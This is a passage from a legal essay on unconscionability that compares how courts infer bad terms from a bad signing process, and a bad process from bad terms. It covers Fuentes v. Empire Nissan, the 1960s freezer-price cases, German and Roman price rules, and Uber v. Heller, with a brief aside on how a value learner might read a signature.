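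Wiley's main concern was that the substantive half of the test would disappear. Suppose, although no court uses points, that a judge scores the unfairness of the process and the terms separately, and strikes down a clause if the scores total at least 10 and each is at least 1. An illegible but perfectly fair clause might score 9 for process and 0 for terms, so the judge would uphold it. If the judge then adds a point to the terms because the clause is illegible, the total reaches 10 and the judge strikes it down because of the process alone, while still appearing to apply both halves of the test.

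He also warned that this would call nearly every form contract into question, because California courts find at least some procedural unconscionability in any contract of adhesion. This seems exaggerated, since a rule about illegible type would affect only illegible contracts, and most forms are readable. But he was right that if unreadable type makes terms unfair, other procedural defects might too, such as a rushed signature or a long sentence, and it is hard to see which defects a court would exclude.

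Presiding Justice Stratton dissented. She was unsure whether fine print in itself could be a substantive defect, but she thought this agreement was one-sided because the company had written the terms and presumably knew them, whereas Fuentes could not have learned them from the page. Stratton thought imposing "unknowable terms" on one party was different from imposing merely confusing ones, and was enough to shock the conscience.

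Stratton's distinction answers part of Wiley's opinion well. Wiley pointed out that the law enforces contracts against people who are blind, cannot read, or do not know the language, and that Fuentes never asked for a clearer copy. But a drafter does not cause a blind signer's difficulty, whereas here the drafter caused the whole problem and gave Fuentes five minutes to deal with it. Even so, the inequality Stratton described is a difference in what each side knew at signing. Printing the same words in larger type would remove it, which suggests that it is a severe form of surprise and not a feature of the terms.

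All seven justices of the state supreme court agreed with Wiley on this point. Justice Groban, writing for six of them, explained that the phrase "fine-print terms", which had misled the Davis panel, means terms that are both hidden and unfavorable to the person who did not draft them, so a fair term in tiny type does not qualify. The court did not expressly overrule Davis, but Ettinger (2026), in *Supreme Court says an illegible contract term might not defeat arbitrability*, reads the decision as disapproving what the panel said about illegibility.

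The rule prevents judges from treating a bad process as evidence of bad terms. It does not address the reverse inference in Williams, where Wright allowed harsh terms to serve as evidence of a bad process. That inference is easier to defend than the one the rule bars, because the size of an arbitration clause's type does not show whether the clause is fair.

### Close scrutiny and the dispute over two agreements

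The justices agreed with Wiley about the print but reversed his decision. He had found nothing wrong with the terms and so had not considered how bad the process was. A clause with no substantive defect is not unconscionable, however bad the process was, but Groban objected that the process determines how carefully a judge should look for a defect. When the process was very bad, the judge must examine the terms closely for unfairness and read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it, and even a low degree of substantive unconscionability may be enough to make the clause unenforceable.

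The agreements needed a close look because they supported different answers on whether the promise to arbitrate still applied. The confidentiality agreements replaced "any and all prior agreements" on their subject, which might include that earlier promise. But the arbitration agreement allowed changes only in a writing signed by the company's president, and the copies in the court file bore only Fuentes's signature. Wiley had concluded that both sides still had to arbitrate, relying partly on the principle that the law strongly favors arbitration. Groban held that this principle only requires courts to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts, and does not favor arbitration when their wording is unclear.

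He was also troubled that the company controlled the missing signature. If it wanted to sue Fuentes in court, it could produce a copy signed by the president and claim that the confidentiality agreements allowed this. If she complained that the arrangement was one-sided, it could point to the unsigned copies and say that it had to arbitrate too. The company had not made the signature argument in the trial court, where Fuentes could have asked for evidence about it. So the justices sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the agreements were one-sided.

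Chief Justice Guerrero dissented and would have sent Fuentes to arbitration. Much of her opinion concerns procedure. She wrote that neither side had raised the factual question about the signature, and that after more than five years of litigation they were no closer to an answer. She also saw nothing in the confidentiality agreements that freed the company from its promise to arbitrate, since arbitrators can grant injunctions and "legal action" can include arbitration. If any doubt remained, in her view, a court should choose the reading that makes a contract valid and interpret it against the drafter only as a last resort.

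Groban answered that a court may save a contract in this way only if the reading fits the parties' intent, and he thought the confidentiality agreements were intended to let the company sue in court. This is a respectable answer, but it doesn't fully meet her most interesting objection, which was that she knew of no authority for letting procedural unconscionability affect what a contract means. Tiny type doesn't change whether "legal action" includes arbitration, any more than it changes whether the terms are fair. If a judge resolves a doubtful phrase against the company because the type was tiny, and then finds the resulting contract one-sided, the judge has again used the type to help prove a substantive defect.

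A court can avoid this by keeping the rule against the drafter separate from the bad process. The rule applies to any contract that one side wrote alone, because that side could have been clearer, so it would apply here even if the type had been large. The court can then use the bad process only to lower the amount of unfairness that Fuentes must show. But Groban's opinion mixes the two ideas in places, and a trial judge could easily do the same.

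There is no sign yet of a ruling on remand, and the case history in GMSR's *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc* ends with the February opinion. A later decision, Cluck v. GEO Secure Services (2026), shows how the question about the two agreements might be decided. The employer in that case had a new employee sign an arbitration agreement and a confidentiality agreement at the same time. The National Law Review's *Separate Confidentiality Agreement Rendered Arbitration Agreement Unconscionable* explains that he had to arbitrate the claims he was most likely to bring, while the employer could take its likely claims to a court in Florida. The Court of Appeal read the documents together and found them substantively unconscionable. Fuentes's case is harder because her confidentiality agreements do not name a court for the company's claims.

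### How the scale came to slide in both directions

California's sliding scale originally gave little weight to a bad process. The state had not adopted section 2-302, but in 1979 it enacted a similar provision for contracts of every kind. The state supreme court set out the modern test in Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services (2000). The employees there had to arbitrate any claim that the company had wrongfully fired them, and could recover only the wages they had lost up to the arbitrator's award. The company had not agreed to arbitrate its own claims.

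The Armendariz court took the sliding scale from Williston's treatise on contracts, where it works in one direction: the harsher the terms, the less a judge should care that the process was regular. The court added "and vice versa", so that a worse process would also reduce the unfairness needed in the terms, but it did not have to apply this addition because the terms in the case were plainly lopsided. The court also set a standard for lopsidedness. An employer with superior bargaining power may not make employees arbitrate while keeping its own access to court, unless it has a reasonable justification based on "business realities". Fuentes relied on this standard when she objected to the confidentiality agreements.

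The second direction became important in OTO v. Kho (2019). Ken Kho was a mechanic at a Toyota dealership in Oakland. A porter brought papers to his workstation and waited while he signed them. They included a dense, 51-line arbitration paragraph in extremely small type. Kho later claimed unpaid wages through a state agency that offers workers an informal, inexpensive hearing. The dealership argued that he had given up that hearing in favor of an arbitration that would run much like a lawsuit.

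The state supreme court had taken the case to decide whether arbitration of this kind is accessible and affordable enough to replace the agency's hearing. But in *OTO, L.L.C. v. Kho*, Corrigan (2019), writing for six of the seven justices, found a definitive answer unnecessary because the procedural unconscionability was unusually high. She wrote that terms that might pass "in the abstract" weigh more heavily toward unconscionability when a party imposes them by an oppressive procedure. The court struck down the agreement.

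Fisher Phillips' *California Supreme Court Provides Valuable Blueprint For Your Arbitration Agreement Strategy*, a law firm's advice to employers, notes that the court accepted that giving up the agency's hearing would not usually make an agreement substantively unconscionable by itself. So a mechanic who had a readable page and time to study it would probably be bound by the same words that would not bind a mechanic who signed in front of a waiting porter. The sliding scale is meant to produce this difference. The hearing was a real benefit, and the court had good reason to ask whether Kho knew he was giving it up for something more expensive.

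Justice Chin, the only dissenter, thought his colleagues had changed the standard for the terms. Littler, another firm that represents employers, agrees with him. Under an earlier decision, an arbitration agreement could replace the agency's hearing if the arbitration was accessible and affordable, and Littler says the Kho majority demanded considerably more. Both descriptions of the case may be accurate. If a court needs less unfairness in the terms to reject an agreement when the process is bad, the employer in practice has to offer fairer terms, though nobody can say in advance how much fairer.

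In Ramirez v. Charter Communications (2024), the process was less objectionable than in Kho, but the terms were much worse. The company's form was an adhesion contract, which California courts treat as procedurally unconscionable to some degree even if the employer hides nothing. Severson & Werson's *Arbitration, Defenses To, Unconscionability, Severance Of Unconscionable Provisions* lists three terms that the court found substantively unconscionable: an exemption from arbitration for many of the employer's claims but few of the employee's, a shortened deadline for bringing claims, and a rule on attorney's fees that conflicted with the state's employment-discrimination statute.

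Ramirez added guidance on the remedy. A judge who finds an unconscionable term can delete it and enforce the rest, or refuse to enforce the agreement at all. Some lower courts had been choosing between these by counting bad terms. The Daily Journal's *Ruling sets new standard for striking down arbitration agreements* reports that the justices rejected any fixed number and told judges to make a qualitative decision based on all the circumstances. The judge should begin by asking whether illegality taints the contract's central purpose. When the case went back to the Court of Appeal, that court doubted that deletion could cure the one-sided exemptions. Removing them would send more claims to arbitration on both sides, so the judge would be replacing a bargain that one party did not properly choose with terms that neither had agreed to.

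A more recent case suggests that the process can also affect the remedy. Duane Morris' *California Court Of Appeal Severs Overbroad And One-Sided Terms* (2026) describes the agreement in Salazar v. CN Motor Company as readable, in 11-point type, with warnings in capital letters before and after the important part. Salazar preferred Spanish, but there was no evidence that he had told the employer he had difficulty with English, and the time pressure he described related to papers he signed later. The Court of Appeal found only a low degree of procedural unconscionability. It still held that several terms were unfair, including a requirement that he deliver his demand for arbitration in person to two managers when the company could send a letter. It deleted those terms and ordered him to arbitrate.

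### Whether a very bad process should be enough

If having only five minutes with an illegible page does not release someone from a contract, it is reasonable to ask whether any flaw in the process could. The Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court weighs whether an unreadable arbitration agreement can bind workers* reported that several justices at the oral argument in Fuentes's case doubted that an illegible agreement could meaningfully bind an employee.

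Scholars who want the process to count for more have generally argued for a stronger sliding scale, not for abolishing the substantive requirement. Melissa Lonegrass, a law professor, argued in 2012 that a sliding scale leaves room for fairness in a doctrine that many courts applied too rigidly. *Sliding Scales of Justice*, a note in the California Law Review, argues for a scale that moves both ways and praises Kho as a novel application of it. The note argues that this approach fits the state's unconscionability statute and lets courts respond flexibly to the problems of form contracts. If judges can act on slight unfairness when the process was terrible, they will rarely have to enforce a seriously bad bargain that somebody signed without knowing its terms.

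Illegibility is also a reason to object to a contract whose terms are all fair, because people consult contracts after signing them to find out what they may do and what will happen if something goes wrong. Groban pointed out that Fuentes would have had to obtain a copy, decipher it and hire a lawyer to discover what she had agreed to, which an employee is unlikely to do before a serious dispute. A readable agreement with identical terms would have been worth more to her. The two-part test leaves out this loss because it is not a defect in the terms or, strictly, in the bargaining.

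The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, filed a brief urging the court to require both procedural and substantive unconscionability. The usual argument for this position is practical. As Wiley observed, most contracts people accept online are take-it-or-leave-it forms. If a defective process were enough by itself, a customer could benefit from a decent contract and then escape it whenever it became inconvenient.

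This argument is persuasive for ordinary forms but weaker for a company that prints its terms so that nobody can read them. Such a company could use larger type at almost no cost and avoid the risk of losing its contract. Groban found it hard to understand why an employer would present an important agreement in that form, and he suggested that the legislature consider legibility rules for employment contracts, as it has for some other kinds of contract. That would be better than having courts pretend that small type makes the terms themselves worse, because a legislature can require readable type directly.

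A court can also refuse to enforce a contract because of the process alone, if it finds that the parties never made one. Fuentes argued that she could not have assented to terms she had no way of reading. California courts have accepted similar arguments when a business put an arbitration clause in tiny print on the back of the signature page, or in small type without mentioning it. Groban left Fuentes's argument for the trial judge and expressed no view on it. Guerrero thought Fuentes had raised it too late and that, in any case, a person can assent to a contract without being able to read it.

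If Fuentes never assented to arbitration, the fairness of its terms doesn't matter, but if she did assent and only unconscionability can release her, their fairness is decisive. Finding that she never assented gives more weight to her lack of knowledge. But it requires explaining why someone who knowingly signs an unreadable page hasn't agreed to its terms, when the law treats someone who signs a readable page without looking at it as having agreed to all of them. The best explanation is probably that the second person could have found out what the terms were.

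### What a readable form would have changed

Wiley's court decided another appeal involving substantially the same arbitration clause on the same day in 2023 that it decided Fuentes's. As described in the California Court of Appeal's *Basith v. Lithia Motors, Inc* (2023), Mohammad Basith had applied to be general manager of a different Nissan dealership and signed the agreement on its website. He created his account on August 2, 2018, and signed ten days later, at 11:28 p.m. He could enlarge the text on his screen and never claimed that he had trouble reading it, but he had to sign to get the job. The same two judges held that he, too, had to arbitrate, and Stratton again dissented. The state supreme court put his case on hold while it considered Fuentes's, then dismissed it at the petitioner's request, according to a California Supreme Court notice (2026).

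Basith had the legible text that Fuentes lacked, and he signed. Fuentes might have done the same, because she wanted the job and would probably have seen a dispute with her employer as a remote possibility. We can therefore infer little from a bad process about what the signer would have done under a good one. The comparison is imperfect, since Basith was applying for a senior job, the two versions of the clause differed in some details, and nobody knows whether he read his.

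Fuentes's misunderstanding is about as well documented as a misunderstanding can be, because the judges could see for themselves that the page was unreadable. There is no evidence of faulty reasoning, since she never had the terms in a form she could reason about. She did lack options, but in a more ordinary way. The company would not have hired her without a signature, even if the type had been larger.

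So her signature is very weak evidence of what she thought about arbitration. A value learner would be mistaken to infer approval from the signature, or dislike from defects in the process like the blurred page. It would need other evidence, such as what she said, before she had a claim, about going to court, or what similar employees choose when they can opt out without risking their jobs.

Under the California test, a court fills this gap by deciding whether the terms are fair, which is not quite the same as deciding whether Fuentes would have accepted them. She might have read an even-handed arbitration clause and refused it because she wanted a jury for any dispute. She will probably still have to arbitrate if the trial judge finds that the obligations were mutual and that she assented. She might also have read the agreements together, seen that the company could perhaps sue her in court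 when she could not sue it, and signed anyway because she needed the work.

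## Jones v. Star Credit (1969) and Uber v. Heller (2020), where bad terms are taken as evidence of a bad choice

The judges in Fuentes's case refused to treat a bad process as proof of bad terms. Courts have been much more willing to infer from terrible terms that something must have gone wrong when the parties agreed to them, as Lord Hardwicke did around 1750. This inference is easiest to test when the bad term is a price, because a judge can compare it with what other people were paying.

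### A $300 freezer for $900

In August 1965 a salesman visited Clifton Jones's household, which was on welfare, and sold them a home freezer for $900. Sales tax, insurance and credit charges brought the total to $1,234.80. The buyers later refinanced the debt, which added more charges. By the trial they had paid $619.88, and Star Credit, the company collecting the money, claimed they still owed $819.81. Nobody disputed that the freezer had been worth at most about $300 at retail when they bought it.

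Sol Wachtler wrote the opinion in *Jones v. Star Credit Corp* (1969) for the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. He held the sale unconscionable under section 2-302 and admitted that deciding the issue was "substantially easier than explaining it". He gave the most weight to the gap between the freezer's $300 value, which presumably included a reasonable profit, and its $900 price. The credit charges alone exceeded the freezer's value by more than $100. Wachtler thought these figures might be enough, but he warned against reducing the section to "a mathematical ratio formula" and added that the buyers had very little money and the sellers knew it. He also cited *Williams* on gross inequality of bargaining power.

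There was little evidence about how the sale was made. Wachtler found no fraud, and he did not describe what the salesman had said or whether the buyers had looked at other freezers. He relied on the price, writing that the disparity in value "leads inevitably to the felt conclusion" that the sellers had knowingly taken advantage of the buyers. That seems a fair conclusion about the sellers, who must have known roughly what freezers cost. It is less informative about the buyers, because a seller can know it is charging triple without knowing why anyone agrees to pay.

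The buyers' poverty is ambiguous evidence. A family on welfare that overpaid by $600 would have to give up far more food and clothing than a rich family would, so it is hard to believe that the buyers didn't mind. But a poor buyer is also more likely to default, which gives even an honest seller a reason to charge more. Wachtler accepted that merchants who sell on credit will build this risk into their prices. He said the risk could not make this sale respectable, but he did not estimate how much of the extra $600 it might explain.

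As a remedy, he rewrote the contract so that the price equaled what the buyers had already paid. This was practical but arbitrary, since the result depended on when they had stopped paying. A court could hardly have used the same reasoning to let a family that had paid only $100 keep a $300 freezer, and a family that had paid the full price would have needed a refund. Even at the reduced price, Jones's household paid about twice what the freezer was worth.

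### Which price to compare

Wachtler relied on several earlier decisions, including the Nassau County District Court's *Frostifresh Corp. v. Reynoso* (1966), in which the evidence of a bad process was much stronger. A salesman negotiated in Spanish with Luis Reynoso and his wife. Reynoso told him that he had one week left in his job and could not afford a refrigerator-freezer. The salesman replied that it would cost them nothing, because they would earn $25 for each of the many sales the company would make to their friends and neighbors. He then gave them a contract entirely in English, which nobody translated or explained. The price was $900, plus $245.88 for credit.

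The Reynosos had not pleaded fraud, so Judge Donovan could not consider it as a defense. He raised unconscionability himself and adjourned the trial so that both sides could present evidence on it. He compared the price with the $348 that the seller admitted paying for the appliance, and allowed the seller to recover only that amount, less the $32 that the couple had already paid. The appeal judges in *Frostifresh Corp. v. Reynoso* (1967) agreed that the contract was unconscionable but thought this remedy too harsh. They also allowed the seller a reasonable profit, necessary trucking and service charges, and reasonable finance charges.

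In *Toker v. Westerman* (1970), a New Jersey case, William and Lisa Westerman had bought a refrigerator-freezer from a door-to-door salesman for $899.98. An appliance dealer who inspected it for them testified that it was a basic model worth $350 to $400 at retail, and that even the most expensive unit of that size had sold for $500. Judge McKenzie said the law should not rescue buyers who merely regret a bargain, but he found a price of about two and a half times the retail value shocking. The seller had already received $655.85, and the judge refused to enforce the balance.

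| Case | Cash price | Benchmark | Ratio | What the seller could recover in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | $900 | About $300, retail | 3 | $619.88 |
| Toker v. Westerman | $899.98 | $350 to $400, retail | 2.25 to 2.6 | $655.85 |
| Frostifresh | $900 | $348, seller's cost | 2.6 | Cost, reasonable profit and charges |

Retail value indicates how much the buyers could have saved by shopping elsewhere, assuming that another store would have served them. The seller's cost puts an upper limit on how much the seller could have gained. A ratio of 2.6 to cost is less extreme than the same ratio to retail value, because every store has to charge more than it pays for its goods. The argument fails without a benchmark, as it did in Star Credit v. Molina (1969), another New York case that McKenzie mentioned. The judge there refused to find the price of a freezer unconscionable because nobody had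 offered evidence of its market price.

McKenzie gave two further reasons for his decision, and neither is convincing. He noted that the Westermans had to seek welfare while making their payments, but that happened after they signed and is irrelevant to whether the price was fair at the time. He also assumed that a door-to-door dealer would have lower overheads than one with a showroom, although there was already evidence that the reverse was true.

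### What the stores' accounts showed

That evidence came from the Federal Trade Commission's *Economic report on installment credit and retail sales practices* (1968), a study of stores in Washington, D.C., where Ora Lee Williams had bought her furniture. Arthur Andersen, an economist at the commission, later summarized the findings in *Issues in Marketing to Low-Income Urban Consumers*. He explains that the staff collected prices and accounts for 1966 from 96 sellers of furniture and appliances. Of these, 65 regularly sold on installments, and 18 of the 65 specialized in poor customers. The staff did not know the customers' incomes, so they counted a store as serving the low-income market if it was in a poor area and did not advertise across the city.

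Goods that cost a store $100 wholesale sold on average for $255 in low-income stores and $159 in general stores, before credit charges. The difference remained when the staff compared similar products. Both kinds of store paid $32.99 for a Zenith stereo, but a general store sold it for $36.99 and a low-income store for $99.95. One brand of clothes dryer cost $149.95 in a general store and $299.95 in a low-income one.

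But the low-income stores were not especially profitable. Their profits after tax were 4.7 percent of sales, compared with 4.6 percent for department stores and 2.1 percent for appliance stores. They earned 10.1 percent on their owners' investment, while the groups of general stores earned 13 to 20 percent. On $100 of goods, a low-income store took in $96 more than a general store, but its profit was only about $5 more than a department store's, and almost all of the rest went to higher costs.

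Andersen reports that higher spending on salaries and commissions contributed more to the markup than bad debts did, though he doesn't give figures for either. Some of this spending went on processing contracts and collecting payments, which is a real cost of lending to people who may struggle to pay, and some went on door-to-door selling. The stores also charged separately for credit, with almost half of their installment lending at annual rates between 26 and 33 percent, so they didn't rely on the markup alone to cover their losses.

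A high price therefore does not prove a large profit. It doesn't prove that the buyer got a good deal either, because a store can spend the extra money on persuading people to buy. In American Home Improvement v. MacIver (1964), one of the precedents Wachtler cited, a customer agreed to pay $2,568.60 for windows, a door and paint. Of that, $800 was the salesman's commission and $809.60 was interest and carrying charges, which left $959 for the materials and the work. The customer got credit for the carrying charges, but it is hard to see what he got for the commission.

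Andersen blamed weak competition. The low-income stores competed by making credit easier to get, not by lowering prices, and customers who worried mainly about whether a store would lend to them had less reason to compare prices. He also observed that most of these customers paid on time, despite the prices and finance charges, and that federally sponsored credit unions in poor areas had lost little money. If he was right, many people who paid $255 were reliable enough borrowers that someone could have charged them less. But he thought ordinary stores had made too little effort to attract them, so the lower price may not have been available to them.

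The study's figures can also be used to check the freezer prices. At the average markup of low-income stores in Washington, an appliance that cost the seller $348 would have sold for about $887, almost exactly the price the Reynosos agreed to pay. Their price might well have passed the business-practice test that Judge Wright adopted in Williams. On the same averages, an appliance like Jones's freezer, which sold for $300 in a general store, would have sold for about $480 in a low-income store, so the $900 price was nearly double even what poor buyers usually paid. The comparison is only approximate, because it applies Washington averages to New York sales and door-to-door companies may have had higher costs than stores. A price of about $900 seems to have been common for freezers sold this way. *Pearson v. National Budgeting Systems, Inc. Respondents' Brief and Appendix*, the buyers' brief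 in a later case, gives a price of $914.03 before credit charges.

### Twice the market price in German and Roman law

American judges never settled on a ratio at which a price becomes unconscionable, but German courts have come close to one. Section 138 of the German Civil Code, which took effect in 1900, voids contracts that offend against good morals. Its second paragraph, on profiteering, applies when one party obtains a benefit clearly out of proportion to what it gives by exploiting the other's predicament, inexperience, lack of judgment or serious weakness of will. A buyer can usually prove the disproportion with an expert witness but often cannot prove the exploitation.

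The courts have therefore developed another route under the section's first paragraph. If what one party gives is worth around twice what it receives, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, presumes that the favored party acted with a reprehensible attitude. For sales of land, the court sets the threshold at 90 percent above the true value. Like Hardwicke, the court reasons that people do not normally make such extraordinary concessions unless they are in difficulty or something has impaired their judgment, and it adds that the favored party knows this.

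The favored party can rebut the presumption, for example by proving that both sides relied on a professional valuation that turned out to be wrong, or that the buyer knowingly paid extra for something of personal importance. In some settings the presumption does not arise. In 2012 the court refused to apply it to an online auction in which a bidder had won what he took to be a €24,000 luxury phone for €782. A seller who starts an auction at a low price risks getting very little in exchange for the chance of a bidding war, so a low final price is not a sign that he was in trouble.

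Roman law had a simpler rule, which later lawyers called *laesio enormis*, or enormous loss. Under a ruling preserved in the sixth-century Code of Justinian, someone who sold land for less than half its true price could undo the sale unless the buyer paid the difference. The seller did not have to prove pressure, ignorance or exploitation. Medieval jurists extended the rule to buyers and to other kinds of contract, and French law still has a narrow version for people who sell land at a loss of more than seven-twelfths of its value. The drafters of the German code deliberately left the rule out.

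Suppose a woman sells a cottage worth $200,000 to a neighbor for $90,000, knowing its value, because he nursed her mother through a long illness. The bare Roman rule would let her cancel the sale if she changed her mind, because the low price is sufficient reason for relief. A German court would treat the price as evidence about the bargain. It would start by presuming that the neighbor had behaved badly, but he could answer by showing why she sold so cheaply.

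A rule about price alone is hard to keep in practice. Austria's Civil Code of 1811 adopted the Roman idea for anyone who gets less than half the value of what they give, but it makes exceptions for people who knew the true value and agreed anyway, people who declared they were paying extra out of special preference, and people whose relationship suggests the contract was partly a gift. Each exception covers a reason someone might sensibly accept a terrible price, so a court that begins with the price still has to ask what the person was trying to do.

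### Heller and the US$14,500 filing fee

Canadian law connects bad terms with a bad process more openly than American law does. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. He earned C$400 to C$600 for a 40-to-50-hour week, or C$20,800 to C$31,200 a year before taxes and expenses. To start work, a driver had to accept a standard agreement about fourteen pages long by pressing "I agree" twice. The agreement required all disputes to go to mediation and then arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, with Amsterdam as the place of arbitration.

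Starting arbitration under Uber's agreement cost about US$14,500 before lawyers' fees, most of Heller's annual earnings. The agreement did not mention the cost. In 2017 he started a class action on behalf of drivers, claiming that they were employees with rights under Ontario's employment-standards law. Uber asked the court to halt the case and send him to arbitration. A judge agreed, on the principle that arbitrators should normally decide whether an arbitration agreement is valid. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one, reasoning that if Heller had to pay US$14,500 to argue that the fee was unfair, nobody might ever hear the argument.

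Justices Abella and Rowe, writing for seven of the nine judges, held the clause unconscionable under a test with two elements. The first is an inequality of bargaining power, meaning that one party cannot adequately protect its interests in making the contract. The second is an improvident bargain, one that unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker. Uber had proposed a stricter test that required a grossly unfair transaction, a lack of suitable advice, an overwhelming imbalance of power and a stronger party who knowingly took advantage. The majority rejected it, reasoning that accidental exploitation hurts the weaker party as much as deliberate exploitation does. Under their approach, Wachtler would not have needed to decide what the freezer company knew.

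The majority described two common kinds of inequality, necessity and "cognitive asymmetry", which correspond closely to a lack of options and to misunderstanding. It recognized that a court should judge the bargain differently in each. In cases of necessity, the weaker party depends so heavily on the other that it would accept almost anything, like a captain stranded at sea who needs a rescue. Almost any deal leaves a desperate person better off than no deal, so the court should ask whether the stronger party gained too much. In cases of cognitive asymmetry, only one side can really understand the terms. The other side may have been better off without the contract, so the court should ask how badly a term hurt them and whether it defeated their reasonable expectations.

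This is better than asking whether the terms are harsh in general. A freezer sold on credit for far more than its usual price is a dreadful bargain for buyers who did not know what freezers cost, since ordinary stores are the right comparison. If no ordinary store would have given the buyers credit, that comparison is misleading, because it uses a price they could not get. The majority suggested that a large departure from the market price could show undue enrichment in cases of desperation too. But the accounts of the Washington stores suggest that a seller can charge a high price and still make only a modest profit, so a court would also need to look at the cost of serving such customers.

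The majority then allowed the two elements to overlap. They wrote that proof of a "manifestly unfair bargain" may support an inference that one party could not protect its interests, because people with equal bargaining power seldom agree to improvident deals. The inference is not automatic. Quoting the legal theorist Peter Benson, they said that courts should step in when they cannot attribute an unfair bargain to "donative intent or assumed risk". The woman with the cottage meant to make a gift, while the seller in the online auction and the moneylender in Earl of Chesterfield v. Janssen both took a gamble.

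Heller's case depended little on this inference. Uber had drafted the form without negotiation and left out the cost of arbitration. A driver would have had to look up an international arbitration body's rules to learn that a complaint about unpaid wages would cost US$14,500. That is direct evidence that drivers did not understand the clause. The majority also quoted Karl Llewellyn's view that people who sign a standard form specifically agree only to the few terms they bargained over and the general type of deal. If he was right, a bad clause in the small print is not a sign that the customer chose badly, because the customer never made a choice about it.

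### Brown's and Côté's objections

Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid but thought unconscionability was the wrong reason. In his view, a clause is contrary to public policy if it bars someone from having disputes decided according to law, whether expressly or by making the only available process too expensive. He would have courts ask whether the cost is out of proportion to the disputes likely to arise and whether the parties adapted the clause to their situation. The parties' relative bargaining power is also relevant, but he did not require it to be unequal. He also said that courts should not use public policy to help someone who merely regrets a proportionate agreement.

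An arbitration lawyer who drives for Uber at weekends might read the whole agreement, know what the fee will be and press "I agree". She would have a weak claim under the majority's test, because she understood the clause and did not need the work. Brown would still hold the clause invalid if it made her likely claims impossible to pursue. His approach is closer to the defense of illegality, and it explains the result in Heller without a theory of what drivers were thinking.

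Brown also complained that the majority had vastly expanded unconscionability while giving courts little guidance on how to apply it. *Heller v. Uber in the SCC, Part 3*, a commentary by the Canadian law firm Lerners, identifies the same practical problem for litigators who have to apply such a broad concept to a particular contract. The complaint has some force because, if a standard form can create the inequality and an unfair term can help to prove it, a court might find both elements in a single clause of that form.

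Justice Côté, the only dissenter, would have sent Heller to arbitration on the condition that Uber advanced the filing fees. She agreed with Brown that unconscionability should require a significant inequality arising from some vulnerability, and that the stronger party must know of it. In her view, the vulnerability had to affect a person's capacity to protect their interests through "autonomous, rational decision making". She thought treating dense standard terms as a source of vulnerability set the threshold so low that it was practically meaningless. Uber could not have known Heller's income or education when he signed up.

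Requiring knowledge is a sensible way to protect businesses from surprises, but it does not help establish whether Heller's choice was flawed. He would have misunderstood the clause just as badly whether or not Uber knew his income. Côté's doubts about the evidence are more troubling for the majority. Their conclusion concerned what "a person in Heller's position" could be expected to appreciate, and she thought the court needed testimony about his finances, his characteristics and how he came to sign. The majority could point out that the agreement did not state the cost, which is true whichever driver signed it, but a generalization about drivers may still be wrong about a particular one.

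Côté also argued that the fees were mutual, because Uber would have to pay them too if it brought a claim. This was formally true, but Uber would rarely need to sue a driver over a small sum, since its apps handle customers' payments and it takes its share from them. Drivers who believe they have been underpaid have to start a claim themselves. Côté also pointed out that US$14,500 is trivial next to the C$400 million sought in the proposed class action. The majority instead considered the awards that someone could reasonably have foreseen for a driver at the time of signing. This seems the better comparison, since the clause required each driver to arbitrate. Côté's proposed condition would have solved Heller's immediate problem, but it would not have helped drivers who saw the fee and gave up before reaching a court.

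### When a bad term shows a mistake

The majority's appeal to common sense contains a gap. It may be true that people with equal bargaining power seldom accept terrible terms. A court that has terrible terms in front of it needs to know something else, which is how often such terms come from a flawed choice and how often from a sound one. The two are related by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

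odds of a flawed choice, given the terms = odds beforehand × (probability of accepting these terms after a flawed choice ÷ probability of accepting them after a sound one)

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people buy freezers. A hundred of them don't know the usual price, and 30 of those agree to pay triple. The other 900 know the usual price and can buy from any store, so only 3 of them pay triple. Of the 33 people who pay triple, 30 didn't know the usual price, so a judge who infers a mistake from the price will be right about nine times in ten.

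Now suppose that 300 of the informed buyers cannot get credit from an ordinary store, and that 60 of them decide a freezer is worth triple the price. The 100 uninformed buyers behave as before, and 2 of the remaining 600 pay triple. The total is now 92, of whom only 30 were mistaken about the price, while most of the others knew it was high but had nowhere cheaper to go. The price is the same in both towns, but in the second, a judge who infers a mistake from the price is wrong about two times out of three. A judge has to get the background numbers from somewhere other than the contract. So does a value learner, and its prior assumptions about what people want will affect its answer.

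One advantage of price as evidence is that, for an ordinary manufactured item, it almost rules out unusual tastes as the reason a buyer paid a high price. Even someone who would pay $2,000 for a freezer if necessary has no reason to pay $900 when the same freezer costs $300 down the road. Paying triple therefore suggests that the buyer did not know about the cheaper store, that the store would not serve her, or that she valued something else in the deal, such as credit or a salesman who came to the house.

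The inference is weaker for anything that has no close substitute. A man who pays twice the market value for his childhood home cannot buy it from another seller, and the premium may be a good measure of what it means to him. This is why the German and Austrian rules allow for special attachment. Judges are also poorly placed to dismiss unusual tastes because they do not share them. If a contract surprises a judge only because he would never spend money that way, his surprise mostly shows how different his life is from the buyer's.

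Some clauses matter only if something goes wrong. The arbitration clause did not affect Heller until he had a dispute, just as the pro rata clause did not affect Williams until she missed a payment. A careful person may reasonably decide not to spend an evening reading fourteen pages of terms to avoid a small chance of a loss, even though a clause in them can turn out to be very bad for that person. So a harsh clause of this kind is fairly good evidence that the signer did not know about it, but poor evidence that the signer reasoned badly.

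Buyers are most likely to notice the price, so a mistake about it is likely to be of a different kind. Jones's household presumably knew that it was agreeing to pay $900, but it may not have known what freezers cost elsewhere, which is a fact about its options and not about the contract. The household would have learned those prices from an hour in an ordinary appliance store, but not from larger print in the contract.

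Sometimes a shocking price does point to a plain misunderstanding of the deal. In *Toker v. Perl* (1969), another New Jersey case, the buyers had agreed to a food plan and thought its price included the freezer. They did not realize they were also signing an installment contract to buy the freezer for $799.95, when it was worth at most $300. The trial judge found both fraud and an unconscionable price. The appeal judges upheld his decision on the fraud alone and expressed no opinion about the price. The price was a clue to the misunderstanding, and evidence of what the salesman had said confirmed it. The paperwork in *Jones* also mentions a "Food A/C" alongside the freezer account, so the sale may have involved a similar plan, but Wachtler did not discuss whether the buyers had misunderstood it.

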